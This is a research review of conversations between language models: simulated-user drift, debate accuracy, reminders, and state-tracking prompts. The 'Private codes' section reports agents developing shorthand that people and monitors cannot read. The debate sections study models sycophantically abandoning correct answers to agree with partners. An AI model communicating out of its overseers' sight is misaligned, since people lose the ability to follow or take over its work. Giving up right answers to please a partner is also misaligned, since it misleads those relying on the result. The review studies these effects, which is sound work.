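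Swapping conversation histories between models gave the clearest result. When a model that had failed a scenario was given the entire conversation, up to the final question, from a model that had passed, it passed in 62.5% of cases. When models that had passed were given a failed conversation, they failed 60.4% of the time. Models given their own earlier conversation always got the same result as before. The history therefore had a large effect on the final answer, whichever model was answering.

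The user's half of the history accounted for much of this. When the team transferred only the user's messages, 45.8% of failures became passes and 54.2% of passes became failures. A driver's reactions during the conversation can therefore lead a respondent to succeed or fail. The respondent's own earlier conclusions also matter. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) hid a small model's earlier conclusions from it just before the final answer, which helped when the model had been sticking to an earlier wrong answer.

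These results show a drawback of CAMEL's rule of one instruction per message. The rule keeps the exchange orderly, but the respondent commits to an answer at each step before it receives the next instruction.

In TurnFlow, Chen and colleagues found that a driver model given the full scenario and left to decide what to say as the user often ended the task early or let a side issue replace the final question. They got more faithful conversations by dividing the work between two language model calls and a set of fixed rules. The first call interprets the respondent's last message, the rules choose the user's next move, and the second call puts that move into words. This design is close to the simulators of 2007, which also stored the goal outside the text of the conversation.

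### Private codes

Drift can also help two models with their task. If they work together repeatedly under a penalty for long messages, they have an incentive to shorten their language, and each shortcut that the partner interprets correctly can become a convention. An outsider who reads only the later messages may not be able to follow them.

Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for studying this under controlled conditions. In one scenario, an alien called a Veyru is dangerously ill on Earth. A stranger can see the symptoms but knows nothing about the alien's anatomy, while a doctor on the phone knows the anatomy but can't see the patient. The patient gets worse as they talk. In another scenario, a spot-the-differences game, the agents developed their own language under pressure.

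The explanation is plausible because time pressure and repetition both favor shorter messages. Confirming it would require running the same scenario with and without the pressure, which the platform allows. But pressure may not be necessary. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) describes a separate study by the start-up Emergence, in which agents running on Claude, Gemini, Grok and other models developed shorthand and gave words new meanings on their own. Up to half of their messages became unintelligible to people.

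Such a driver may still be working well, but its owner can no longer tell from the transcript. Schmidt Sciences adds that a person who needs to take over from one of the agents could not continue the conversation.

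## When do two models agree too easily?

A developer can have a second model review the first one's answer, or have two models debate until they agree on one. Either method helps only if a model with the right answer can keep it when the other model gives a wrong one. If it gives up the right answer just to agree, which is called *sycophantic agreement*, the pair becomes less accurate even though the models agree more.

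A transcript rarely shows whether a model has given in to its partner or noticed a real mistake of its own, because in either case it may write that its partner makes a good point. Researchers therefore use questions with known answers and record each model's answer before it sees any other reply.

### Counting in both directions

Suppose a driver and a respondent disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the driver is right on 60 and the respondent on 40. After they discuss every question, the driver switches to the respondent's answer on 30 questions it had right and 20 it had wrong. The two now agree on 50 questions instead of none, but the driver's right answers have fallen from 60 to 50.

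This driver gives way half the time whether it is right or wrong. It loses because it was right more often to begin with. In general, let *p* be the share of questions that a model gets right at first, *c* the share of those right answers that it then gives up, and *k* the share of its wrong answers that it corrects. Its accuracy changes by

(1 − *p*)*k* − *pc*,

so talking pays only if *k*/*c* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). A model that starts out right 60% of the time has to be one and a half times as likely to drop a wrong answer as a right one. At 90%, it has to be nine times as likely.

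### Debate since 2023

Most of the evidence comes from *multi-agent debate*, which Yilun Du and colleagues proposed in 2023 as a way to make models' answers more accurate. Several models, often copies of one, first answer a question separately. In each later round, every model reads the others' answers and reasoning, then answers again. At the end, the program usually takes the majority answer. None of the debaters drives the conversation. In another 2023 design, by Tian Liang and colleagues, two models argue and a third judges.

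Early tests of debate between models found gains on factual and mathematical questions, as Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) recount in *The Cost of Consensus*. But the instructions did little to keep a model from abandoning a right answer. The prompt for later rounds, reproduced in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025), presents the other debaters' solutions as "additional advice" and asks for an answer. It doesn't ask the model to defend its first answer or look for errors in the advice.

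### Peacemakers and troublemakers

Yao and colleagues define sycophancy between models as excessive agreement in which a model puts harmony ahead of its assigned job. A sycophantic debater abandons a right answer to agree with another debater's wrong one, and a sycophantic judge repeats a confident or polished argument without checking it.

The team ran five-round debates with Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions from many subjects) and CommonsenseQA. Their main measure was the *disagreement collapse rate*. Of the questions on which the debaters first disagreed and at least one was right, this is the share on which they did not all end up with the right answer. The name is slightly misleading, because a debate also counts as a collapse when one debater defends the right answer to the end and its partner never accepts it.

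The team also measured how often a debater gave up a right answer, and had GPT-5 mini score from 0 to 100 how far each debater copied the others instead of reasoning. Across the CommonsenseQA debates, the two measures correlated at 0.902. Yao and colleagues conclude that debaters usually lose right answers through superficial agreement. But part of the correlation arises because the measures overlap. The scoring prompt told GPT-5 mini to look for debaters that changed their answers to match the others, which includes debaters that swap a right answer for a partner's wrong one.

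The table gives the accuracy of two-model debates in per cent. For the mixed pair, the "one model" column shows the accuracy of the better model.

| Debaters | Test | One model | Debate | Debate with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | MMLU-Pro | 66.5 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| Two Llama | MMLU-Pro | 62.9 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Qwen and Llama | MMLU-Pro | 66.5 | 65.8 | 72.3 |
| Two Qwen | CommonsenseQA | 85.5 | 83.6 | 86.7 |
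| Two Llama | CommonsenseQA | 85.0 | 83.7 | 85.3 |
| Qwen and Llama | CommonsenseQA | 85.5 | 81.0 | 86.5 |

Without a judge, five of the six pairs did worse than one model answering alone. Groups of three beat the single model in six of eight tests, and two Qwen models with one Llama reached 73.0% on MMLU-Pro. Voting may explain part of the groups' advantage, since two debaters who disagree have no majority, while three usually have one. The team compared debates with a single answer, not with a vote among independent answers.

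Debates with a judge always beat the single debater, but the judge was Qwen3-32B every time. When all the debaters were Llama models, the judged debates scored slightly below Qwen answering the questions alone, so a developer with access to that judge would have done better to ask it directly. On questions where one of two debaters was right, the judge picked the right one only 54 to 64% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

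Yao and colleagues varied agreeableness with eight system prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and disagrees when necessary to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony even if that makes it less accurate. They tried the possible combinations. Two Qwen models scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on CommonsenseQA, and did worst when both were peacemakers. The best groups generally combined the two characters, so the team recommends a mix, since a debater that is somewhat willing to yield can adopt another's correct answer. The pairing of Qwen with Llama was an exception on CommonsenseQA, where it scored highest, at 82.1%, with two troublemakers.

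These gains are small. The same pairs scored 83.6% and 81.0% with no instruction about agreeableness, and even the best combinations stayed below the 85.5% that one Qwen model scored alone. The prompts mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where 5.9 points separated the best and worst combinations of Llama and Qwen. Changing the judge's agreeableness made little difference. The results support avoiding two peacemakers more clearly than using any particular mix.

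### What does the partner's argument add?

Debate may improve a model's answer partly because the model considers the question again, not only because it reads its partners' opinions. To separate these effects, Bertalanič and Fortuna had ten copies of a small model answer a question, revise their answers twice and then vote. In the debate condition, each copy read the other nine copies' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In a second condition, each copy received the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In a third, the program replaced the partners' reasoning with reasoning about unrelated problems. The third condition measures the effect of a longer prompt separately from the content of the partners' reasoning.

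GSM-Hard consists of math word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard consists of exam questions in subjects such as physics, logic and accounting. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Test | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
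| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Revising alone beat debate in every row, although the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. In the first row, debate scored 33 points higher than a single answer, and copies that revised without reading each other scored 35 points higher, so comparing debate only with a single answer would overstate its benefit.

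Debate increased agreement. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 90.1% of the Qwen copies ended on the same answer after a debate, compared with 81.7% after revising alone, but accuracy was six points lower after a debate. Debate also made right answers more likely to disappear. On GSM-Hard, at least one of the ten Qwen copies had the right answer to 64.5% of the problems after a debate, compared with 70.3% after revising alone. The prompt had included a warning that the copies' partners "may be wrong".

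On GSM-Hard, Ministral's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 31.3% when the prompt contained unrelated reasoning, and to 20.7% when it contained the partners' reasoning. Roughly 17 of the 28 lost points therefore came from having extra text in the prompt, and 11 from what the partners wrote. Some of the loss may instead be due to the limit of 350 tokens per answer on this test. Under the same limit on MMLU-Hard, 82.2% of Ministral's answers had been unusable, and the researchers raised the limit for that test only. The unrelated reasoning was also an imperfect control, because it consisted of worked solutions that might have helped with arithmetic. That could be why Qwen did better on GSM-Hard with it than with revising alone.

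Bertalanič and Fortuna partly blame the final vote. When copies of Qwen debated MMLU-Hard questions, they corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and abandoned 12.9% of their right ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna treat this as a gain that was then lost in the vote. But the two rates apply to groups of different sizes. If about 60 of every 100 answers were right at the start, the copies would have abandoned 7.7 right answers and corrected 7.6 wrong ones, leaving accuracy almost unchanged before the vote.

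Showing each copy fewer partners didn't help much. On GSM-Hard, Qwen copies took the most common answer among their partners 73.4% of the time when they saw nine partners and 69.4% when they saw two, though these rates include cases in which that answer was right. The debates used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens as revising alone. All three models are small, but a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model conformed even more in a brief trial.

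### When corrections outnumber collapses

Debate had better results in a larger study, *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, September 2026). Three copies of a model answered MMLU-Pro questions and then debated for three rounds. In the paper, a *collapse* is a change from a right majority to a wrong one, and a *correction* is the reverse.

The study found 253 collapses in 6,925 debates. In the 6,525 debates run locally with open models, there were 251 collapses and 804 corrections, a net gain of 553 correct answers, or about 8.5 percentage points. Always keeping the first majority answer would have prevented every collapse but made the overall results much worse. Nearly all of these debates used three small models, so stronger models may not show the same gain.

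Overall accuracy can reveal little about what a debate changes. Before debating, most of the three copies of GLM-4.6, a larger model, were right on 152 of 200 questions. During the debates, the copies lost six of those right majorities and corrected five of the 48 wrong ones, so accuracy moved only from 76.0% to 75.5%. It fell even though they corrected 10.4% of wrong majorities and lost only 3.9% of right ones, because right majorities were three times as common.

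How often a model changes its answer does not reliably predict how often a correct majority will collapse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers about equally often, but 2.15% of Claude's correct majorities collapsed, compared with 8.46% of Llama's. Among the Qwen models, the collapse rate ranged from about 5% to 48%. Reasoning before answering made collapses less common but did not eliminate them. With low reasoning effort, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b lost 43 of 1,384 correct majorities and corrected 78 of 488 wrong ones. With medium effort, it lost 33 of 1,491 and corrected 49 of 402.

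Li, Liu and Yuen also compared debate with revising alone, and their results seem to contradict those of Bertalanič and Fortuna. In 12 settings, revising alone was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate. Most of that gap came from ties, because three copies that revise separately may end with three different answers, and the main analysis counts a tie as wrong. When ties received partial credit, the results ranged from 1.6 points in favour of debate to 0.4 points in favour of revising alone. A vote among ten copies is less likely to tie, which may be why debate helped so little in Bertalanič and Fortuna's study.

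When three copies of R1-Distill-Llama-8B debated the hardest questions in the MATH benchmark, they lost 72 of 1,037 right majorities and corrected only 22 of 80 wrong ones, yet accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.4%. Judging by the published counts, the gain came from the 207 questions without a first majority, about 91 of which ended with the right one. Debating only those undecided questions would have raised accuracy to about 85%. But the same rule would have lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy after debate on MMLU-Pro, at low effort, from 73.3% to 71.5%, because that model corrected more majorities than it lost. Whether to debate questions that already have a majority depends on the model, and a developer can find out by running a sample of questions and counting how many majorities are corrected and how many are lost.

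### Selective agreement

Some researchers doubt that sycophancy explains why models tend to converge. Cau, Pansanella and colleagues changed their view on this. Their February 2025 preprint, *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, named sycophancy as one of the models' main characteristics, but the version published that August is titled *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*.

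The experiment used 140 copies of either Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B. They discussed the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Each copy had an opinion on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. In each round, the program paired copies at random, and one copy in each pair argued for its opinion while the other accepted, rejected or ignored the argument. The listener's opinion could then move by one point. Over 30 rounds, the copies gathered around one or two opinions.

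Cau and colleagues reason in a revised manuscript that if sycophancy caused this, the listener should accept whatever it hears. Instead, Mistral copies accepted more than 60% of arguments from a partner who agreed with the statement more than they did, and as few as 20% from one who agreed less. Llama copies accepted arguments from the two kinds of partner at more similar rates, so the case for selective agreement is stronger for Mistral.

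The researchers also simulated simple agents that always accept their partner's view. Most of these agents ended in strong disagreement, which never happened with the language models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because agents that start evenly spread over the scale and always step towards their partner should gather near the middle. Something besides acceptance must have pushed the simulated agents to strong disagreement.

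Models that agree selectively may still agree for bad reasons. Mistral copies discussing the statement that the ship was the same came to agree with it, and those discussing the statement that it was completely different came to agree with that. They seem to have favoured whichever statement the program gave them, though they weren't simply giving in to their partners. Both models also changed their opinion after more than half of the arguments that a classifier had marked as fallacious.

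Two models can also converge without either influencing the other, if both return to an opinion they already had from training. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026), in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, estimated the effect of such biases separately from the models' influence on each other. Pairs of copies of a model discussed 12 statements, on subjects from vaccination to pizza, for five rounds. After each round, the researchers asked both copies about the statement and its negation. A model that tends to agree with both is biased towards agreeing with any statement. A statistical model then divided each change of opinion into a pull towards the partner, a pull towards the model's usual opinion on the subject, a pull towards agreement with any statement, and an effect of who spoke first.

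For most of the six models, the model's usual opinion had the largest effect, followed by its partner's influence. In GPT-4o and Grok, the partner tended to have more influence than the usual opinion, and the bias towards agreement was close to zero. That bias was strong in Llama and negative in Qwen. Grok's copies did not move closer together, and Grok similarly kept its position in Ko and Geiping's debates.

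Selective agreement and sycophancy can both occur, under different conditions. The evidence for selective agreement comes from a question with no right answer, and it shows only that the models don't accept everything. In the debate studies, models gave up answers that were demonstrably right, which a selective model can also do. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) accepts selective agreement as the mechanism behind convergence, but notes that no earlier study had compared formal explanations across several models under the same conditions.

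### A driver that gives in

A driver may give in to a respondent that hasn't offered an argument, whereas a debater has at least read one before it concedes. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) introduced two tests of whether user simulators give in too easily, and *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied them to newer models.

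The first tests whether the driver sticks to its question. In one example, the driver, playing the user, has asked who wrote the song "Come On Up to the House". The assistant says it isn't sure and offers to talk about the song's themes or cover versions. An LLM judge passes the driver if it asks again and fails it if it accepts the offer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed with "i mean the song — who wrote it?"

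In the second test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, such as where one would find a bee gathering pollen. The assistant says it is unsure and asks what the user thinks. GPT-5.4, playing the user, replied "field of flowers" and failed because it gave the answer it was supposed to be asking for. The assistant's question reached GPT-5.4 under the "user" label, which probably triggered its training as an assistant.

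Such a leak can spoil a test of the respondent, which may repeat the answer and get credit for it. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the dental receptionist will offer to waive the fee, and the patient's system prompt mentions that the practice can do this. If the patient passes that on and the receptionist then offers the waiver, the developer can't tell whether it would have done so without the hint.

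A simple program scores the second test. It fails any reply that contains one or two of the answer options and passes any reply that contains none or all of them. It would therefore fail a person who asks whether the answer might be "orchard", as real users do, and pass a driver that hints at "somewhere with lots of blossom". For the first test, Sun and colleagues report no study that checked the LLM judge against human readers.

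They also don't report how often each model insisted or leaked, only a combined score that also covers things like how varied the opening messages are and whether the text passes as human writing. GPT-5.4 scored 0.575 out of 1, GPT-5 nano 0.324, and a small model the team had trained to simulate people 0.930. Each test examines a single reply, so even a perfect result would not show that a driver keeps insisting. A respondent that deflects three or four times in a row would be a harder test, and closer to a real call with a reluctant receptionist.

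## Which prompts keep the conversation on its goal?

A developer who rents a model over the internet can change little about it except the text it receives. Most attempts to keep a driver on its goal therefore add text: a list of forbidden habits, a reminder, a correction written for that point in the conversation, or a form that the driver fills in before it speaks. The form has had the best results so far, at least on long tasks and with larger models, while the list of forbidden habits has the weakest support.

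### Forbidding the habit

The informal survey of February 2026 included a system prompt meant to stop GPT-5.2 from building procedures. The prompt contained nine bans, including ones on frameworks, version numbers, code, decision trees and talk about how AI systems think. It ended with a request for a natural conversation, like one a person would have. Two copies of the model then received the usual invitation to discuss whatever they wanted.

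The two copies began by discussing people who are busy but unsatisfied and whose days all feel alike. By turn 22, one copy was using a decision procedure in everyday language, asking the other to pick two words from short lists on behalf of a "hypothetical person" and promising a ten-minute task in return. The final message gave rules for writing a paragraph, such as including a concrete noun in the second sentence and not using the word "maybe".

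Three runs with the same bans and an opening line about climbing stayed on that topic. The copies discussed slipping feet and overloaded hands in technical detail, but they kept finding new things to say. GPT-5.2's earlier conversation about climbing, without the bans, had ended in two repeated lines. Bans and a topic together did better than either alone, though this comparison is based on very few conversations.

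The bans may not have caused the improvement. In the earlier climbing conversation, both copies behaved as assistants and offered each other advice. Under the new prompt, each described its own trouble on the wall, which gave the other something to respond to. The request to talk like a person could explain that change by itself, and a run with only that sentence would show whether it does. CAMEL's ban on flipping roles was not reliable either.

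### Repeating the goal

A reminder repeats the goal near the end of the model's input. *Drift No More?* tested this on drivers that played customers of a shop or an airline, restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7, where each customer message counts as one turn. The drivers were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B, all several generations old.

To measure drift, the team compared each driver with GPT-4.1, which received the same goal and history. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If *q*(*y*) is the driver's probability for token *y* and *p*(*y*) is GPT-4.1's, the divergence between them is

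*D* = Σ *q*(*y*) log(*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)),

which is 0 when the two models agree exactly. Suppose that only "yes" and "no" are possible, and that the driver gives "yes" a probability of 90% while GPT-4.1 gives it 50%. The divergence is then about 0.37. A driver that pursues its goal in unusual words also scores as drifting, so the team had another OpenAI model, o1, grade each message from 1 to 5 for its fit with the goal and the character.

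The reminders lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12% and raised the average grade from about 2.8 to 3.4. Another table in the paper also shows a drop in divergence, but its values are very different and the reductions are larger, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The team also argues that reminders lower the level at which drift settles. In the rewriting task, they fitted a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

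*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ

Divergence stops changing at the level −*a*/*b*. With reminders, this level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Without reminders, the divergence stayed within a range over eight turns, but the fit doesn't show that anything was correcting it. The team reads a negative *b* as a force that pulls the model back towards its goal, but random variation is a simpler explanation. If the divergence varied at random around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and *b* would be near −1. The fitted values for these runs were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43.

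### Restating the role, or correcting it

*Prompting Against Persona Drift*, from September 2026, is the most detailed comparison of reminders. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. Each model played one student with strong symptoms and one with moderate symptoms, and DeepSeek also played the friend. The team chose ADHD because psychologists have a questionnaire for rating its symptoms from observation. The study ran 25 conversations of 28 messages each for every combination of model, symptom level and condition, 1,200 in total.

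After every four messages, the same four models acted as judges. They read only those four messages and rated each of 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 54 points. A falling total means the student shows fewer of the symptoms described in its prompt.

The six conditions differed in what the program inserted and when:

- The short reminder was two sentences that told the student to remember the persona in its system prompt.
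- The restatement repeated the entire persona.
- For the specific correction, a monitor (a further copy of DeepSeek) read the persona, the last four messages and the rating for each symptom. It then wrote two to four sentences on what the student should do differently.

On the fixed schedule, the program inserted text after messages 8, 16 and 24. In the other conditions, it checked the total every four messages, starting at message 8, and acted only if the total had moved by about 4.3 points or more from its first value.

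| Inserted text | Timing | Typical number of insertions | First and last score | Later decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0 | 27.5, 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | fixed | 3 | 26.9, 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | after detected drift | 5 | 26.6, 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona | fixed | 3 | 26.3, 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona | after detected drift | 4 | 26.2, 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | after detected drift | 3 | 26.6, 18.9 | 87% |

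The percentages cover only the decline after the eighth message, when an insertion could first have an effect. By then, students without help had already lost roughly 8 of the 20 points they would lose in total. Over the whole conversation, the restatement prevented about a third of the loss, the short reminder a fifth and the specific correction three fifths (calculated from the scores in the table). An insertion before the eighth message might therefore help more than a later one, but the team did not test this.

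Sending reminders only after the student drifted had no clear overall advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule, even though it led to more reminders. The team suggests that this approach always reacts late because the student must drift first. A developer who would use a monitor only to time a standard reminder can save the expense.

The effect of each insertion also wore off fast, which is not surprising, since the program deleted the inserted text after a single reply. On the fixed schedule, the score barely changed over a stretch of four messages that began with an insertion, and fell by about five points over a stretch without one, though the second figure includes the steep early decline. In separate runs, five insertions helped only slightly more than three, though they should have helped much more if the effect fades that fast. The average loss between checks fell from 2.66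 to 2.40 points with the short reminder and from 2.19 to 2.12 with the restatement.

Repeating the whole persona seems a better default than the short reminder. For students with moderate symptoms, repeating the persona still helped, while the reminder had no reliable benefit. Deleting the text afterwards is probably also wise, because the Salesforce team's identity reminders stayed in the models' history and the models copied them.

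The 87% figure warrants more caution than the others. The monitor received ratings for the same 18 symptoms that later measured success, so it could tell the student to display what the judges would count. No human readers checked the judges. The monitor's target for each symptom was the student's own first rating, so it would preserve the opening performance even if that was poor. This condition also combined a view of the recent conversation, the ratings and advice from another model, and the experiment can't show which of them helped.

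Some of the decline may come from the scoring rather than a real failure. A student who has already described the lost homework has little reason to describe it again, but judges who see only the latest four messages will score its absence as a missing symptom. The student also had to stay in character but didn't need to get anything from the friend, so the experiment is a better guide to keeping a role than to finishing a task.

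### Writing down what has happened

A driver with a task to complete must also keep track of its progress. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (Teja, Talur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver that has to book a hotel room for Monday and, if that fails, try Tuesday and then Wednesday. When the assistant reports that Monday is full, the driver asks for Friday instead of Tuesday.

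The team built 500 errands of this kind from hotel, train, taxi, restaurant and sightseeing bookings. Some steps depended on earlier ones, such as booking a taxi for an hour after the train arrives. The instructions were about 929 words long, and the errands had between 11 and 38 steps. A script determined which bookings would succeed, and the driver could get the result only from the assistant's reply. The *Goal Success Rate* is the share of errands in which the driver made every request in the right order, with the right details and nothing extra.

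The team tried five prompts with Qwen3 235B, an open model from Alibaba. The assistant in these runs replied tersely.

| Prompt | Goal Success Rate |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | 72.6% |
| Instructions repeated at the end of every prompt | 64.2% |
| Running summary of attempts and results, current task, next action | 80.0% |
| Structured list of options tried and remaining, without results | 35.0% |
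| ReUST: structured list with the last result and the next action | 93.2% |

In ReUST ("Reasoning + User State Tracking"), the driver writes a record before each message, which the program does not pass on. The record contains the current task, the fixed details, the options already tried, the options left, the last reply and the next action. When a request for the 06:00 train fails, the driver moves 06:00 from the remaining options to the tried ones and enters a request for the 07:00 train as its next action.

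The list without results did poorly because, in 252 of the 500 errands, the driver booked a taxi and then requested the other car models on the list. The list showed which options were left but gave the driver no place to note that it no longer needed them. An incomplete form can therefore work worse than no form. The summary, which did include results, beat the plain instructions by seven points, and ReUST's full record added another thirteen.

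Repeating the goal made this driver worse, although reminders had helped in the two previous studies. Teja and colleagues do not test why. One plausible reason is that a persona stays the same throughout a conversation, whereas the Monday instruction stops applying once Monday is full. Repeating 929 words of instructions gives the driver every option again, including the ones it has used up, without indicating how far the conversation has progressed.

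The effect of ReUST depended on the model. It raised the success rate from 81.0% to 93.6% for two medium-sized models and from 84.6% to 97.4% for DeepSeek V3.1, the largest. For Qwen3 32B, the smallest, it lowered the rate from 25.2% to 16.8%. With the record, that model got the details of its requests right more often but did worse at making the right kind of booking at each step.

How the assistant replied mattered almost as much as the prompt. With plain instructions, Qwen3 235B succeeded in 62.8% of errands when the assistant named only the task that had succeeded or failed. It succeeded in 92.8% when the assistant repeated the details of the attempt, which gave the driver a record it would otherwise have had to keep itself. ReUST raised the two figures to 96.0% and 94.2%, so it helps most when the assistant's replies contain little detail. It also makes tests fairer, because a developer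 comparing a terse assistant with a talkative one would otherwise blame the terse one for the driver's mistakes.

A second model can keep the record instead of the driver, as in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The method first splits the customer's goal into parts, such as facts about the customer, rules of behaviour, tasks, requirements and preferences. After each exchange, the second model updates the status of every part. A task can be complete, incomplete or "attempted", which means the driver did what it could but the assistant or the system prevented it from finishing. The driver receives the updated list before it writes its next message.

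Mehri and colleagues had first read about 50 randomly chosen conversations and sorted the failures. Confusing or forgetting parts of the goal made up 33% of the failures. Another 23% were contradictions, such as when a customer who had no card details to hand made some up. Ending too early or never ending accounted for 21%, running out of messages for 12%, and getting stuck on one part of the goal, or stopping after it, for 11%.

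The status list raised the share of goal parts that the driver fulfilled by up to 5.4 points. Repeating the goal before each message worked about as well on average. Across five models and three sets of goals, the driver fulfilled an average of about 81% of goal parts with neither aid, 82.8% with the repeated goal and 82.7% with the status list. The team concludes that the list generally works better, and it came out ahead in ten of the fifteen comparisons, but one model, Gemma 3 27B, did much worse with it on one set. The list also had an advantage in the scoring, because the driver was reading the same kind of status report that the team used to grade it.

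In the airline test, drivers without any aid attempted or completed at least 94% of their tasks but kept only 41 to 66% of their rules of behaviour. The scoring was strict, since one breach counted against the whole conversation, and human annotators agreed with the automatic verdicts on these rules only 73% of the time. Still, the ban on fees in the dental call is a rule of behaviour, the kind of instruction a driver is most likely to break even when it succeeds in moving the appointment.

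### Staying on the user's side

In *ISE*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a driver to produce training data for models that operate a computer. The driver played people such as a product manager who wanted a report, and the respondent did the work on a real system.

The driver's prompt included a *perspective lock*, an instruction to act as a provider of information and not take on the assistant's role. It also required the driver to advance one step at a time. After an opening overview, each message had to confirm what the respondent had just done and add the single most useful next request. The driver had to move on after a success and restate or repair the request after a failure. Each time, it filled in three fields: whether the job was complete, the next message, and the reason for that message.

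The team then searched 202,997 of the driver's messages for 23 phrases typical of an assistant, such as "I'd be happy to". Only 40 messages, or 0.02%, contained one. The team ran no comparison without the rules, so the low rate could be due to the model or the task instead. The team had also discarded conversations that the driver never marked complete, and these may have included the worst ones. Searching for set phrases also misses many role changes, and might well have missed Gemini's message to the hotel, "I've saved that offer for you".

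The one-step rule may lower the quality of the respondent's work, since the earlier experiments with split instructions found that respondents tend to do worse when requirements arrive in pieces. A developer who wants the best possible report should probably give the respondent all the requirements at once, but one who wants to know how it copes with an ordinary customer should give them in pieces.

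### Speaking through a tool

A recent alternative changes the format in which the driver speaks and keeps the wording of the goal the same. Many models can use *tools*, which means the model writes a structured request, a program carries it out, and the result is added to the conversation under its own label. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) made talking to the partner one of these tools. The driver sends a message as a tool request and receives the partner's answer as the result. The driver also keeps its private reasoning from earlier turns, which the ordinary format in this study discarded.

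The team tested Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash in four settings, including haggling over second-hand goods. They scored a buyer's deal by its margin. If *t* is the price the buyer is aiming for, *m* the midpoint between the buyer's and the seller's target prices, and *p* the price they agree on, then

margin = (*m* − *p*) / (*m* − *t*).

With targets of $80 and $100, the midpoint is $90, so a deal at $85 scores 0.5 and a deal at $80 scores 1. Failing to reach a deal scores 0. The tool format raised Qwen's average margin from 0.51 to 0.73 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.51, compared with ordinary conversation with reasoning switched on. The buyers bargained harder, but the share of conversations that ended in a deal fell by only one or two percentage points.

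The drivers also repeated their own phrases less and were better at ending the conversation. In a set of social situations with private goals, the share of conversations that reached the turn limit fell from 24.0% to 3.1% for Qwen and from 12.4% to 4.5% for DeepSeek.

The retained reasoning does not explain all of this, because Qwen still did better with the tool format than in an ordinary conversation that kept its reasoning. Chen and colleagues suspect that the format draws on the models' training in long tasks with tools. The labels may also help, because the seller's words no longer reach the driver as a message from a user it should help, which removes one source of pressure to say yes. The study did not separate these explanations, and it did not count how often the drivers took on their partner's role.

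### A prompt for the dental appointment

The system prompt below applies these results to Ana Ruiz's call. Nobody has tested the prompt as a whole, and several of its lines have little support beyond common practice.

| Line of the prompt | Evidence |
|---|---|
| You are Ana Ruiz, a patient. You are talking to the receptionist of your dental practice. | CAMEL's prompts also open by naming both roles. Untested on its own. |
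| Move your appointment from Tuesday at 10:00 to Thursday. Any time on Thursday will do. | A more explicit goal helped GPT-5 Mini in the investment test but made little difference to most other models. |
| Do not agree to a fee. If the receptionist asks for one, refuse it and ask for the change without it. | Mehri and colleagues found that drivers broke rules of behaviour far more often than they neglected tasks. Saying what to do instead is untested. |
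| You cannot book appointments or waive fees. Do not offer the receptionist help. | Adapted from the perspective lock. Luo and colleagues rarely saw assistant phrases with it but ran no comparison. |
| Make one request at a time and wait for the answer. | Luo and colleagues and Teja and colleagues both use such a rule. Neither team measured its effect. |
| If the receptionist asks for a detail that you do not have here, say that you don't have it. | Mehri and colleagues use a similar line. Untested on its own. |
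| Before each message, write private notes: your role, your last request, the answer, what you have tried, what is still open and your next step. | Notes on attempts, results and next steps raised Qwen3 235B's success rate from 72.6% to 93.2% but hurt Qwen3 32B. In the Salesforce test, models echoed less when they stated their role first. The combination is untested. |
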